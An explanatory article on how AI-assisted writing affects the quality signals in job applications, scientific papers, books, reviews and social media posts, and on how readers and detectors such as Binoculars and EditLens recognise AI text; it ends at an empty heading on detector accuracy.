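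The risk also depends on who supplied the facts. If a model proofreads the boiler owner's reply and changes £90 to £900, the owner can easily notice the error. If it expands the owner's notes into a reply listing five causes, the owner can vouch for only one of them. When a program posts unattended, accuracy depends entirely on what information the model has and how often it fills gaps with unsupported claims.

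Checking a claim against its source takes far longer than generating it, and Wiki Education's staff spent much more time repairing the flagged articles than the editors had probably spent creating them. The organisation now requires anyone whose text Pangram flags to do this checking themselves, by quoting the source passage that supports each claim before the text can return to Wikipedia.

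## Is good writing harder to find?

Good writing is probably harder to find than it was before ChatGPT, even though there may be no less of it. People publish more, and much of the extra text is weak, so good pieces make up a smaller share. Writers can also polish text with almost no effort, so readers can no longer treat polish as a sign of care. Researchers have documented one or both changes in job applications, scientific papers and books, but they have much less evidence on ordinary forum and social media posts.

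### Dilution and cheap polish

Polished prose can help readers find good posts, because people with something to say usually take more trouble over their writing. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts, of which 20 are good, and 80% of the good posts are polished but only 20% of the weak ones are. There are then 16 good polished posts and 16 weak ones, so a reader who opens only polished posts finds a good one half the time, compared with one time in five for a reader who opens posts at random.

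Then everyone gets a language model, and 95% of both good and weak posts are polished. Now only one polished post in five is good, the same as in the forum as a whole, so polish no longer helps readers find good posts. If people then add another 100 weak posts, equally polished, the share of polished posts that are good falls to one in ten.

| | Good posts | Weak posts | Polished and good | Polished and weak | Good share of polished posts |
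|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Polish becomes cheap | 20 | 80 | 19 | 76 | 20% |
| Weak posts double the total | 20 | 180 | 19 | 171 | 10% |

Bayes' rule expresses the same result as odds:

odds that a polished post is good = (good posts / weak posts) × (share of good posts polished / share of weak posts polished)

The odds that a polished post is good equal the odds that any post is good, multiplied by how many times more likely good posts are to be polished than weak ones. In an example forum with 20 good posts and 80 weak ones, where good posts are four times as likely to be polished, the odds are 1/4 × 4, or even. A reader must then open an average of two polished posts to find a good one. If AI makes weak posts just as likely to be polished, the second factor falls from 4 to 1 and the average rises to five. If 100 more weak posts are then added, the first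 factor falls from 1/4 to 1/9 and the average rises to ten, although the forum still has 20 good posts. A site can raise the first factor by demoting weak posts, but only a new signal of quality can raise the second.

### Why a signal has to cost something

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how something like polish can reveal a quality that nobody can see. His main example was education. Employers can't observe ability, but they can observe a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree may be worth the trouble only for the able, and it then tells employers something even if the course taught nothing useful. This is called costly signalling, and it works when

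cost to the able < reward for sending the signal < cost to the less able

Suppose a carefully tailored job application is worth $5 to an applicant in improved chances of being hired. Writing it takes $2 worth of time for a programmer who understands the job and $8 worth for one who would have to look everything up, so only the first programmer writes one. If a model can produce it for ten cents, both send one, and the employer can't tell from the applications which of them understands the job.

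Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this theory on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals on nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, covered how well the proposal was tailored to the job, such as whether the applicant had read the post and understood the task. The other four were generic, such as correct English and a professional tone. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same applicant got no points for tailoring.

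Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. By the spring of 2024, the same increase in score was worth a price cut of only about $15. Employers had been right to value high-scoring proposals, because applicants who spent longer on their proposals scored higher and, once hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. But among proposals written with an AI tool that the site introduced in April 2023, those that took longer to write scored lower.

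Before ChatGPT, these employers valued tailored proposals but showed no detectable preference for proposals that did well on the generic criteria. Freelancers can perfect one letter and send it to a hundred employers, so good grammar reveals little about their interest in a particular job. On a forum, the equivalent of a tailored proposal is an answer that addresses the details of the question, and a model can now write that too.

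Employers also had more to read. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. "Employers are receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes", Galdin said in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers there hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real effect is probably smaller, because the measured value of a good proposal fell by less than half. Even in the simulation, the total benefit to employers and workers fell by only 1%, partly because less able applicants charged less and nobody spent time on writing.

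Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site over eight months of 2023. Only subscribers to certain plans could use the AI tool, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Access to the tool led applicants to submit more tailored proposals, especially those who had tailored theirs least before. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a private message from the employer fell by 52%. Employers paid more attention to applicants' records instead, and the correlation between the site's reputation score and getting a message rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in overall hiring or wages, though they followed the market for only five months after the launch.

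Both studies use data from the same site, so neither independently confirms the other. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that models improve weaker applicants' cover letters most. But the improved letters didn't lead to more interviews, because the gains were mainly in standard passages that influence recruiters less.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

The broadest evidence on writing as a sign of quality comes from scientific papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

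The team estimated AI use by comparing the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in versions rewritten by an OpenAI model. They counted authors as adopters from their first paper with clear signs of AI. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

Across archives, the increase ranged from 43.0% to 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7% to 46.2% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names and workplaces are a crude guide to native language, but the pattern fits the idea that models most help people who find writing in English hardest.

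Some of the rise in output may not be due to AI. Researchers submit more papers in a productive year, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so they may appear to adopt AI during busy periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

They measured complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is closely related to the reading grade used for the Change.org petitions. Their main measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and it also held for promotional language.

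Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose are less likely to be published. If AI had merely made complex prose uninformative, there would be no such link. Authors with weak results may rely most on the model's wording, or careful authors may simplify it. Reviewers may also mark a paper down because it sounds like AI, in which case their scores partly reflect suspicion of AI use.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their result is good evidence that reviewers can no longer use complex language as a shortcut for judging a paper's quality. It is weaker evidence of a large increase in bad papers, because it compares simple with complex papers separately among AI-assisted and unassisted papers and doesn't show whether AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

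AI seems to have helped researchers find a wider range of earlier work. After adopting it, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv papers through Bing also opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than before, relative to visitors from Google. So AI may make obscure papers easier to find, although it may also make good papers harder to recognise by their prose.

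### Three times as many books

Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel find in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) that the average new book now has fewer readers and lower star ratings. Books with detected AI text made up more than half of releases in 2025, and they account for the overall decline.

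AI books and other books differ in readership mostly because of who writes them. Authors whose earlier books sold poorly were much more likely to take up AI (Conversable Economist, *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books*, 2026). Authors who were active before ChatGPT have kept up their output of books without AI text, so AI books have so far added to the supply rather than replacing other books.

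The number of good books can grow even as the average book gets worse, just as the repair forum ended up with more useful replies although their share fell. With three times as many titles, the 150th-best new book can be better than before. An earlier version of the study found this pattern on Amazon, where the top 100 books in each category and month were no better than before, but the books ranked below them had improved.

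Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. In January 2026, in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they calculated that AI could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. A later version put the gain at 7% for 2025, and the newest describes it only as modest. In the simplest form of their model, the surplus per person is proportional to

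log(1 + sum of *e*^quality over all books)

Every extra book, even a bad one, raises this total, because the estimate doesn't subtract the time readers spend looking through bad books. It therefore shows that readers have a somewhat better selection, but not whether they can find the good books in it.

Sales give a better idea of what readers find. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles, 12.1% of early sales and 10% of the titles in the top 5% by sales. Buyers therefore still favoured books without much AI text, although none of the books disclosed whether they contained any. But the AI-heavy novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about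 20% in spring 2026, and one of them earned $643,000.

The study reports that the number of novels selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. This gap probably overstates the fall in revenue per book, because the sample starts empty in January 2023 and fills up with ageing books, which usually sell less. Comparing each book's sales up to 90 days after release avoids that problem. By this measure, revenue per selling book fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books with no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the fall was generally larger where AI books were more common. If revenue per book keeps falling, some authors may stop writing, which would make good books scarcer as well as harder to find.

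### Reviews and answers

A product review is useful partly because writing one takes effort, but a firm that wants to damage a rival can now have a model write a dozen plausible complaints in a minute. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) looked for signs of this in 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. The researchers compared the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link the review to a real transaction, so they treated unverified reviews as the ones AI might have affected and verified reviews as the comparison group.

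After these dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. They note that Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and may be better at catching firms that praise themselves than firms that attack others.

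The evidence that AI caused the shift is weak. The researchers could not see who used AI, and neither the length of reviews nor their similarity changed significantly. The margins of error allow for differences between companies, but all the companies share the same ten dates, so a few unusual weeks could have produced much of the result. Even if AI did cause the shift, a change of 0.017 stars would hardly affect anyone's choice of a business, though a burst of fake complaints could hurt a small firm.

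Rewriting reviews with AI may also make recommendation software work less well. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, trained such software on TripAdvisor hotel reviews and on AI-generated versions matched to the same ratings. The human reviews produced better recommendations, although the AI versions were better than no text at all. This was a simulation, but it suggests that smoothing a review can remove details the software could use. For example, if a model removes a guest's complaint about thin curtains, the software can't use it to infer that the guest cares about sleep.

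On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, AI seems to have helped some people write more often and more concisely. Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found that users who wrote with AI posted almost 17% more answers a day than those who didn't, as Alsup (2025) reports in *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*. Their answers were about 23% shorter and easier to read, unlike the petitions on Change.org, which were longer and harder to read. A programmer asking why some code fails wants a solution, so the person answering has less reason to pad.

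People who relied heavily on AI contributed less, which Shan and Qiu attribute to the mental effort of checking and refining its output. The reported measures do not include answer accuracy. They also leave out anyone who stopped visiting because a chatbot now answers their questions, and a site can lose many of its human contributors this way while those who remain post more.

### Making authors explain their papers

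One response to the ease of writing with AI is to ask authors for something a model can't readily do for them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. It listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, even though it had limited each author to five. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, grew even faster, from 12,000 for 2025 to 60,000 for 2027.

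STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that advance or solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee expects many more mediocre papers, but it also worries about good results whose authors can't answer basic questions at the conference. It allows authors and reviewers to use AI and now publishes all submissions under their authors' names.

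Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without one counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This fits Spence's condition well, because someone who got a proof from a model must learn it before recording an explanation that a person who already understands it could record in an afternoon.

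The rule has gaps. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides and organise the talk, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question, so a confident speaker could read out a script. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it's too early to know whether the videos help.

A video shows whether an author understands a result, but not whether the result is true. That suits a conference, where people meet to discuss their work. It would suit a repair forum less well, because someone with a leaking boiler needs a correct answer more than an author who can explain it.

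### Was polish ever a fair signal?

Defenders of AI-assisted writing can reply that polish was never a fair test of quality. Judging by polish favored people who grew up speaking English or could pay an editor, and it led readers to overlook good ideas in clumsy prose. The results from science support this, since the researchers who probably found English hardest gained the most from AI.

Suppose a reader of the invented forum has time for ten posts and picks them at random from the polished ones. Before AI, each good polished post had about a one in three chance of being read, and the four good but unpolished posts had none. Once nearly everything is polished, every good post has a chance of about one in ten. That is fairer to the four, but the reader now finds two good posts instead of five, and the rest are weak. After the extra weak posts arrive, every post's chance falls to about one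 in twenty, so even the writers of those four posts lose half of what they had gained.

The fairness argument is therefore a good reason not to bring the old signal back, but readers still need a new one. It has to be easy to produce for people who have something to say and hard for those who don't, regardless of how good their English is.

Employers on Freelancer.com have already turned to reputation as a replacement. A reputation is hard to fake, but newcomers don't have one, and it may not be a very accurate guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that applicants' visible characteristics, including their record on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that journal editors may likewise fall back on authors' status and institutions, which would undo some of the benefit AI has brought to outsiders.

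Writers of any skill can include concrete detail. A boiler owner who says they paid £90 and have had no trouble for two years sounds credible even with poor grammar. But a language model can easily invent such details, so readers can rely on them only where someone can check them. Trustpilot provides a check for reviews by linking them to real transactions. Elsewhere, a photograph of the repair or a test that runs a programmer's code could do the same.

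A site can also limit how much each person posts. Freelancer.com gives free members six bids a month, and STOC allows five papers per author. Limits give people a reason to submit only their best work, but they work only if one person can't pose as many. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a romance author who reportedly published more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names. Requiring real names would prevent that and give readers someone to hold responsible for a text, but it would also silence people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

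Some of the old signal may survive in the text. Most freelancers who used the AI tool sent its draft with little or no change, but the same person was more likely to get a job offer when they spent longer editing. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted proposals. Editing may not be the whole cause, because people may edit more when a job suits them. But employers couldn't see who had used the tool or for how long, so if editing helped, they were responding to something the applicant had added to the draft.

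## Do readers notice AI-assisted writing, and how do they respond?

Most readers can't tell AI-generated text from human writing, and when they aren't told who wrote it, they often prefer the AI version. On LinkedIn, posts written with more AI assistance get slightly more engagement than the same author's other posts. But when researchers gave AI tools to people in live discussions, the participants wrote more and, with some of the tools, had a lower opinion of what they read. About half of American consumers say AI has made content worse. These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because likes and comments don't measure a post's value to readers.

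### Who can recognise AI text

Ordinary readers are about as accurate at telling AI writing from human writing as they would be by guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people scored news texts on whether a machine had written them, and gave AI and human texts almost identical scores, even when the AI was a small model that anyone can download. Teachers may do slightly better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

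People who often write with language models are much better at recognizing AI-written text than people who don't. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read 60 short articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines. The four freelancers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, yet their confidence in their answers was 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. The five who often wrote with such models flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% of the human ones.

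As with detectors, wrong flags matter more where AI text is rare. If AI wrote one post in ten, only 11% of the posts the first group suspected would be AI-written, compared with 76% for the second group.

The less experienced readers relied on the wrong clues. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, though people actually make more. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed when every expert in an article sounded the same.

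These five readers then judged another 240 articles, some by newer models and some that the researchers had tried to disguise. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles, because they looked for different things and seldom made the same mistake. But one of them recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model, and none of the disguised ones, because this reader took slang and contractions as proof of a human author. Someone reading a forum judges alone, without a group to correct such mistakes.

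Nine people are a small sample, and the models date from 2024. A reader who has learned to spot AI writing by the word "testament" may need to learn new signs when a new model stops using it. The AI articles were entirely machine-written, so the experiment provides little evidence about posts that a person drafted and a model rewrote.

### What readers prefer when nobody tells them

Readers who can't recognise AI text have to judge it on how it reads, and it usually reads well. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each, working from the writer's paragraph, their bullet points, or only a 0–100 rating of how strongly they agreed with the proposal. Writers could edit the AI version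 to reflect their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. The researchers then had another 10,017 people rate both versions, without mentioning AI to them.

On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted versions 9.5 points higher for clarity and 23.4 points higher for informativeness. About a third of the AI versions were generated from a number alone, so the model had to make up all the reasons. Ratings changed most for these versions, by an average of 10.5 points across all the scales, compared with about 5 or 6 when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Readers attributed the invented reasons, which may have been good arguments, to writers who might never have thought of them. The higher ratings for informativeness therefore don't mean that readers learned more about what the writers thought.

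AI assistance also made writers seem more confident, more extreme in their opinions and more educated, and it quadrupled the odds that readers took them for native English speakers. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained 18.3 points for confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained only 2.6. This made the writers seem more alike, so readers found it harder to tell who was unsure.

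These impressions affected what readers did. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 people 20p for each paragraph they read and let them pass some of it to the paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return a share. Readers passed on 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than unassisted ones on a 100-point scale. Both effects came mainly from paragraphs in which the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. Where that had changed little, readers passed on only 0.58p more, and the AI versions were no more persuasive than the originals.

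Taste in fiction depends on the reader's training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared human-written excerpts with excerpts from AI models given only a prompt and some examples. Readers with master's-level training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts, by nearly eight to one for quality. College-educated general readers picked the AI excerpts 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. These general readers hardly agreed with each other about individual excerpts, so their average preference combines very different tastes.

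In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), even trained writers preferred a text that they later learned came from a model, and many then said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that people tend to favour passages with a human author's name on them, so all these preferences depend on readers not knowing the source.

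### Four AI tools in a live discussion

Readers in blind comparisons judge isolated texts by strangers. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, studied conversations instead, in an experiment that *Scientific Reports* published in 2026. They put 680 Americans into groups of five, and each group spent ten minutes on each of three threads, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The researchers randomly assigned each group to have either no AI or one of four tools, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

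- a chat assistant, which answered questions in a sidebar
- a conversation starter, which proposed ways to respond to a comment
- a feedback tool, which suggested improvements to a draft
- a suggestion tool, which offered three finished replies: one that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was neutral

| Tool | Used it at least once | Effect on taking part | Quality of others' comments | Rating of replies received (1 to 5) |
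|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 94% | More willing to join discussions | Lower | −0.18 (may be chance) |
| Conversation starter | 72% | More even participation | Lower | −0.29 |
| Feedback | 75% | No clear change | No clear change | −0.09 (may be chance) |
| Suggested replies | 64% | More willing to join discussions | No clear change | +0.07 (may be chance) |

All four tools made comments longer. People with the chat assistant averaged 28.6 words per comment, versus 18.8 without AI. All four also led to more dislikes, although the suggested replies drew more "love" reactions too. No tool made participants think better of other people's comments. Participants with the chat assistant or the conversation starter found those comments less informative and lower in quality.

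The last column shows participants' ratings of replies to their own comments, adjusted by regression for age, education and other characteristics. In a simpler comparison, Møller and colleagues found significantly lower ratings for every tool except suggested replies. After adjustment, only the decline for the conversation starter is clearly larger than chance would explain. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the regression treats people in the same conversation as independent, and each tool had only 27 or 28 groups.

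Pasted AI text can't explain most of the decline. Only 13% to 16% of the comments in the chat groups overlapped directly with the assistant's wording, and the share was similar for the conversation starter. The tool that supplied finished replies did the least harm. People chose the agreeing reply about half the time, and recipients may simply like being agreed with. The conversation starter may have encouraged people to comment when they had little to say. People often used it to ask questions, which keep a thread going but don't inform anyone.

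Participants also found the discussions less authentic, and many described AI-assisted comments as robotic, generic or impersonal. In the groups with AI, they suspected 38% to 44% of the other members of using it. In the groups without AI, they suspected 14%, although nobody had a tool. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that participants could recognise AI text, because those in the AI groups had a tool themselves and could easily guess that others did too.

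Møller and colleagues also report that AI lowered the quality of the conversation that followed, even among people who didn't use it. This is plausible, since a bland comment gives the next person little to respond to. But they don't estimate this effect separately, and everyone in an AI group had the tool. A group's lower ratings could therefore mean that comments written without AI also got worse, or only that the AI-assisted comments brought down the average.

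Political essays written with AI help thus seemed more informative to readers, while discussions written with AI help seemed less informative. The setting is probably the main reason. Readers may enjoy a single well-organised paragraph by a stranger. In a conversation, they want a response to what they said, and they notice generic phrasing more easily after reading the same four people for half an hour.

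### Which posts get engagement on LinkedIn

On a real platform, people can ignore posts they don't like. Wu, Ng and colleagues examined engagement in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, a study from November 2026. They collected 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from between June 2025 and February 2026. A detector called EditLens gave each post a score from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The researchers then compared posts by the same author, using the 106,968 authors who had at least two posts in the sample:

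log(1 + engagement) = β × AI score + author effect + controls + error

The author effect removes lasting differences between authors, and the controls are month, day of the week and number of followers. The estimate of β was 0.152, so a rise of 0.1 in the AI score went with 1.5% more engagement. For the median post, which had 66 reactions and 5 comments, that is about one extra reaction. Even a rise from 0 to 1 would mean only about 16% more engagement.

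To see why AI-assisted posts did better, Wu and colleagues measured ten features of each post, including its length and whether it had a link. They estimated each feature's contribution as

share explained = (change in feature as AI score rises × feature's association with engagement) / β

Length, measured as the logarithm of the word count, accounts for about 60% of the association between AI assistance and engagement (0.291 × 0.313 / 0.152). AI-assisted posts also contained fewer links, and posts with links got less engagement, which accounts for another 34%. Explicit requests for engagement account for about 5%. Some other features worked in the opposite direction, and all ten together account for 92%. Posts with the same features therefore got almost the same engagement, regardless of how much AI was used.

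This is a correlation, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused the extra engagement. An author may use AI for an important announcement that would have drawn attention anyway. The detector may also give careful writing a high score, since it put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in its highest category. The calculation with features has the same weakness, because an author with more to say writes a longer post, and people may like it for what it says rather than its length.

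Authors whose average AI score was 0.1 higher than others' got about 4% fewer reactions per post but 13% more comments. Some of those comments may mean very little, since the fifth of authors who used AI most asked readers to comment in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the fifth who used it least. One author, for example, promised to send a guide to making money on LinkedIn to anyone who commented "TRUST".

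AI-assisted posts were also less positive in tone than the same author's other posts, though only by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each 0.1 rise in the AI score. On the web at large, AI text is more positive than human text. Perhaps LinkedIn users, who often announce new jobs and thank their colleagues, already write so positively that a model can't add much. More positive posts got more engagement, so tone doesn't help explain why AI-assisted posts did better.

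### More reactions for posts that readers value less

Engagement shows that some people clicked on a post, but not whether they learned anything or what everyone else thought of it. In the discussion experiment, people could press a dislike button, and they used it more in every group with AI. LinkedIn has no such button, so a reader who feels a post wasted their time usually scrolls on.

Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. The first is 100 words long and links to its source; 60 people like it and 100 find it a waste of time. A model expands the second to 200 words and leaves out the link. This one gets 66 likes, perhaps because its length suggests effort, but 300 people find it a waste of time. The author sees 10% more likes. If the site ranks posts by likes, it shows the longer post to more people, even though three times as many readers found it a waste of time.

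These numbers are invented, but a single experiment with the conversation starter showed a similar pattern, in which more activity didn't mean better discussion. In the groups that had the tool, comments written with its help had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply than other comments, though it may not have caused the extra replies because participants chose when to use it. People in those groups also gave lower ratings to the replies they received than people in groups without AI did.

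Greater length and the lack of a link, which explain most of the LinkedIn result, can be bad for readers because longer posts take more time to read and posts without links are harder to check. But a full explanation can also be better than a brief remark with a link to someone else's article. Engagement increases either way, so an author who looks only at engagement has no reason to find out whether the post is better or worse for readers.

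Authors whose AI use increases tend to get more engagement and write more. Wu and colleagues followed 44,936 people over time and compared the first half of each person's posting period with the second. Those whose AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half and wrote 22.8% more words in total. Those whose score hardly changed wrote 6.8% fewer words. If AI causes the extra engagement, authors are being rewarded for using it while they add more text to readers' feeds.

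Developers of AI tools face a similar incentive. Röttger and colleagues built a version of their writing assistant that chose, from several drafts, the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the extremity the AI added by more than half. But writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph only 49% of the time, down from 59%, partly because these drafts made them sound less confident and less clear. Warning writers that AI might make their views seem more extreme had no detectable effect on how often they edited the text.

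### What complaints about AI content can show

When researchers ask about AI content in general, many people are dissatisfied. In a March 2026 survey by Gartner, a business research company, 49% of U.S. consumers said generative AI had made content quality worse, as did 57% of millennials and younger people (*49% of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse*, 2026). Gartner surveyed only 307 people, so even with a perfectly random sample, the 49% figure could be off by nearly 6 percentage points either way.

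The question was about "content", which includes images and video as well as text. The answers also can't show whether quality has fallen, because people can complain only about the AI material they recognise. Suppose half of the AI posts in someone's feed are good and half are bad, and the reader recognises 10% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Then 86% of the AI posts they recognise are bad. This reader would conclude that AI content is mostly bad, but might still pick the AI version in a blind comparison.

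The bias can also run the other way. A reader who trusts a fluent paragraph with an invented fact in it is harmed but doesn't know to complain. People may also be right about their feeds as a whole while liking most AI posts individually, if there are now too many posts or they all sound the same. Separating these possibilities would take repeated measurements of what people read and what they got from it, which an opinion survey doesn't provide.

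Surveys about buying habits have a similar limit. In Gartner's *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI in Consumer-Facing Content* (2026), half of the 1,539 Americans surveyed said they would rather buy from companies that don't use AI in their advertising and other messages. But in an experiment reported in *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement*, consumers preferred social media posts written by GPT-4 to posts written by people. Both results can be true, since someone can like an advertisement's wording and still object to how the company produced it. But a company that knows its customers can't recognise AI text has little reason to act on that objection.

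## Can software tell which text was written with AI?

Software is much better than most readers at recognising long English texts that a model wrote entirely. In independent tests from 2025 and 2026, the best commercial detectors caught nearly all such texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of long human texts. They are less reliable on very short posts, on other languages and on text that a person and a model wrote together, which is much of what people post online.

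Watermarks and provenance records are two alternatives to guessing from style. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer puts into its output. A provenance record is signed data about who or what made a text and how. Unlike detectors, both require cooperation.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

Binoculars, the free detector used in several of the web studies, relies on language models' tendency to pick likely words. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability *p*. The surprise of the token that follows is −log₂ *p* bits. After "my boiler keeps losing", a model might give "pressure" a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit of surprise, and "patience" 1/64, or 6 bits. Perplexity measures the average surprise over a whole text and tends to be low for machine-written text.

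Low perplexity alone is a poor test, because some requests lead to surprising text whoever writes it. Binoculars therefore uses two related models and calculates

score = surprise at the actual words / surprise expected if the other model had chosen them

with both averaged over the text. Suppose a person's post about boilers averages 3.6 bits where 3.2 would be expected, which gives a score of 1.13. A model's post on the same subject averages 2.4 bits and scores 0.75. If someone asks the model for boiler advice in the voice of a pirate, the result might average 4 bits, more than the human post. But the other model's pirate would be surprising too, at perhaps 5 bits, so the score is 0.8 and still looks like a machine's.

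This method needs no examples of AI text, but it fails on human text that the models have memorized. He and Govindan used Binoculars to study machine-written websites, and it led them to misclassify a site hosting the Bible.

### Learning from examples

Pangram instead uses a neural network trained on many examples of human and AI text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call their training method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". They run an early version of the detector on a large collection of human writing and collect the texts it wrongly flags as AI. For each one, a language model writes a counterpart on the same subject. The network then trains on both texts, so it has to learn how they differ rather than, say, how formal reviews differ from casual ones.

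A trained detector gives little explanation for its results. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, cannot show a copied source as evidence. An accused writer receives only a score, which they cannot check.

The developers of EditLens, the detector in the LinkedIn study, had AI models edit human texts, measured how much each result differed from the original, and trained a network to predict that difference from the edited version alone. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and above 0.63 as AI-generated. Some of the clues are single words. "Notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. The commercial detector Pangram now uses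 EditLens technology for mixed text, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

A single editing score can hide an important difference. *MixDetect* (2026) defines the overall amount of AI editing as

amount = share of the text affected × how heavily the model changed that share

A 300-word post that a model lightly corrects throughout might score 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the model instead writes 60 of the 300 words from scratch and leaves the rest alone, the post also scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The first post may be a proofread account of a real repair, while the second may contain an invented paragraph. *MixDetect* scores each word to separate such cases, and its totals for whole texts agree closely with those of EditLens.

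### How accurate are detectors now?

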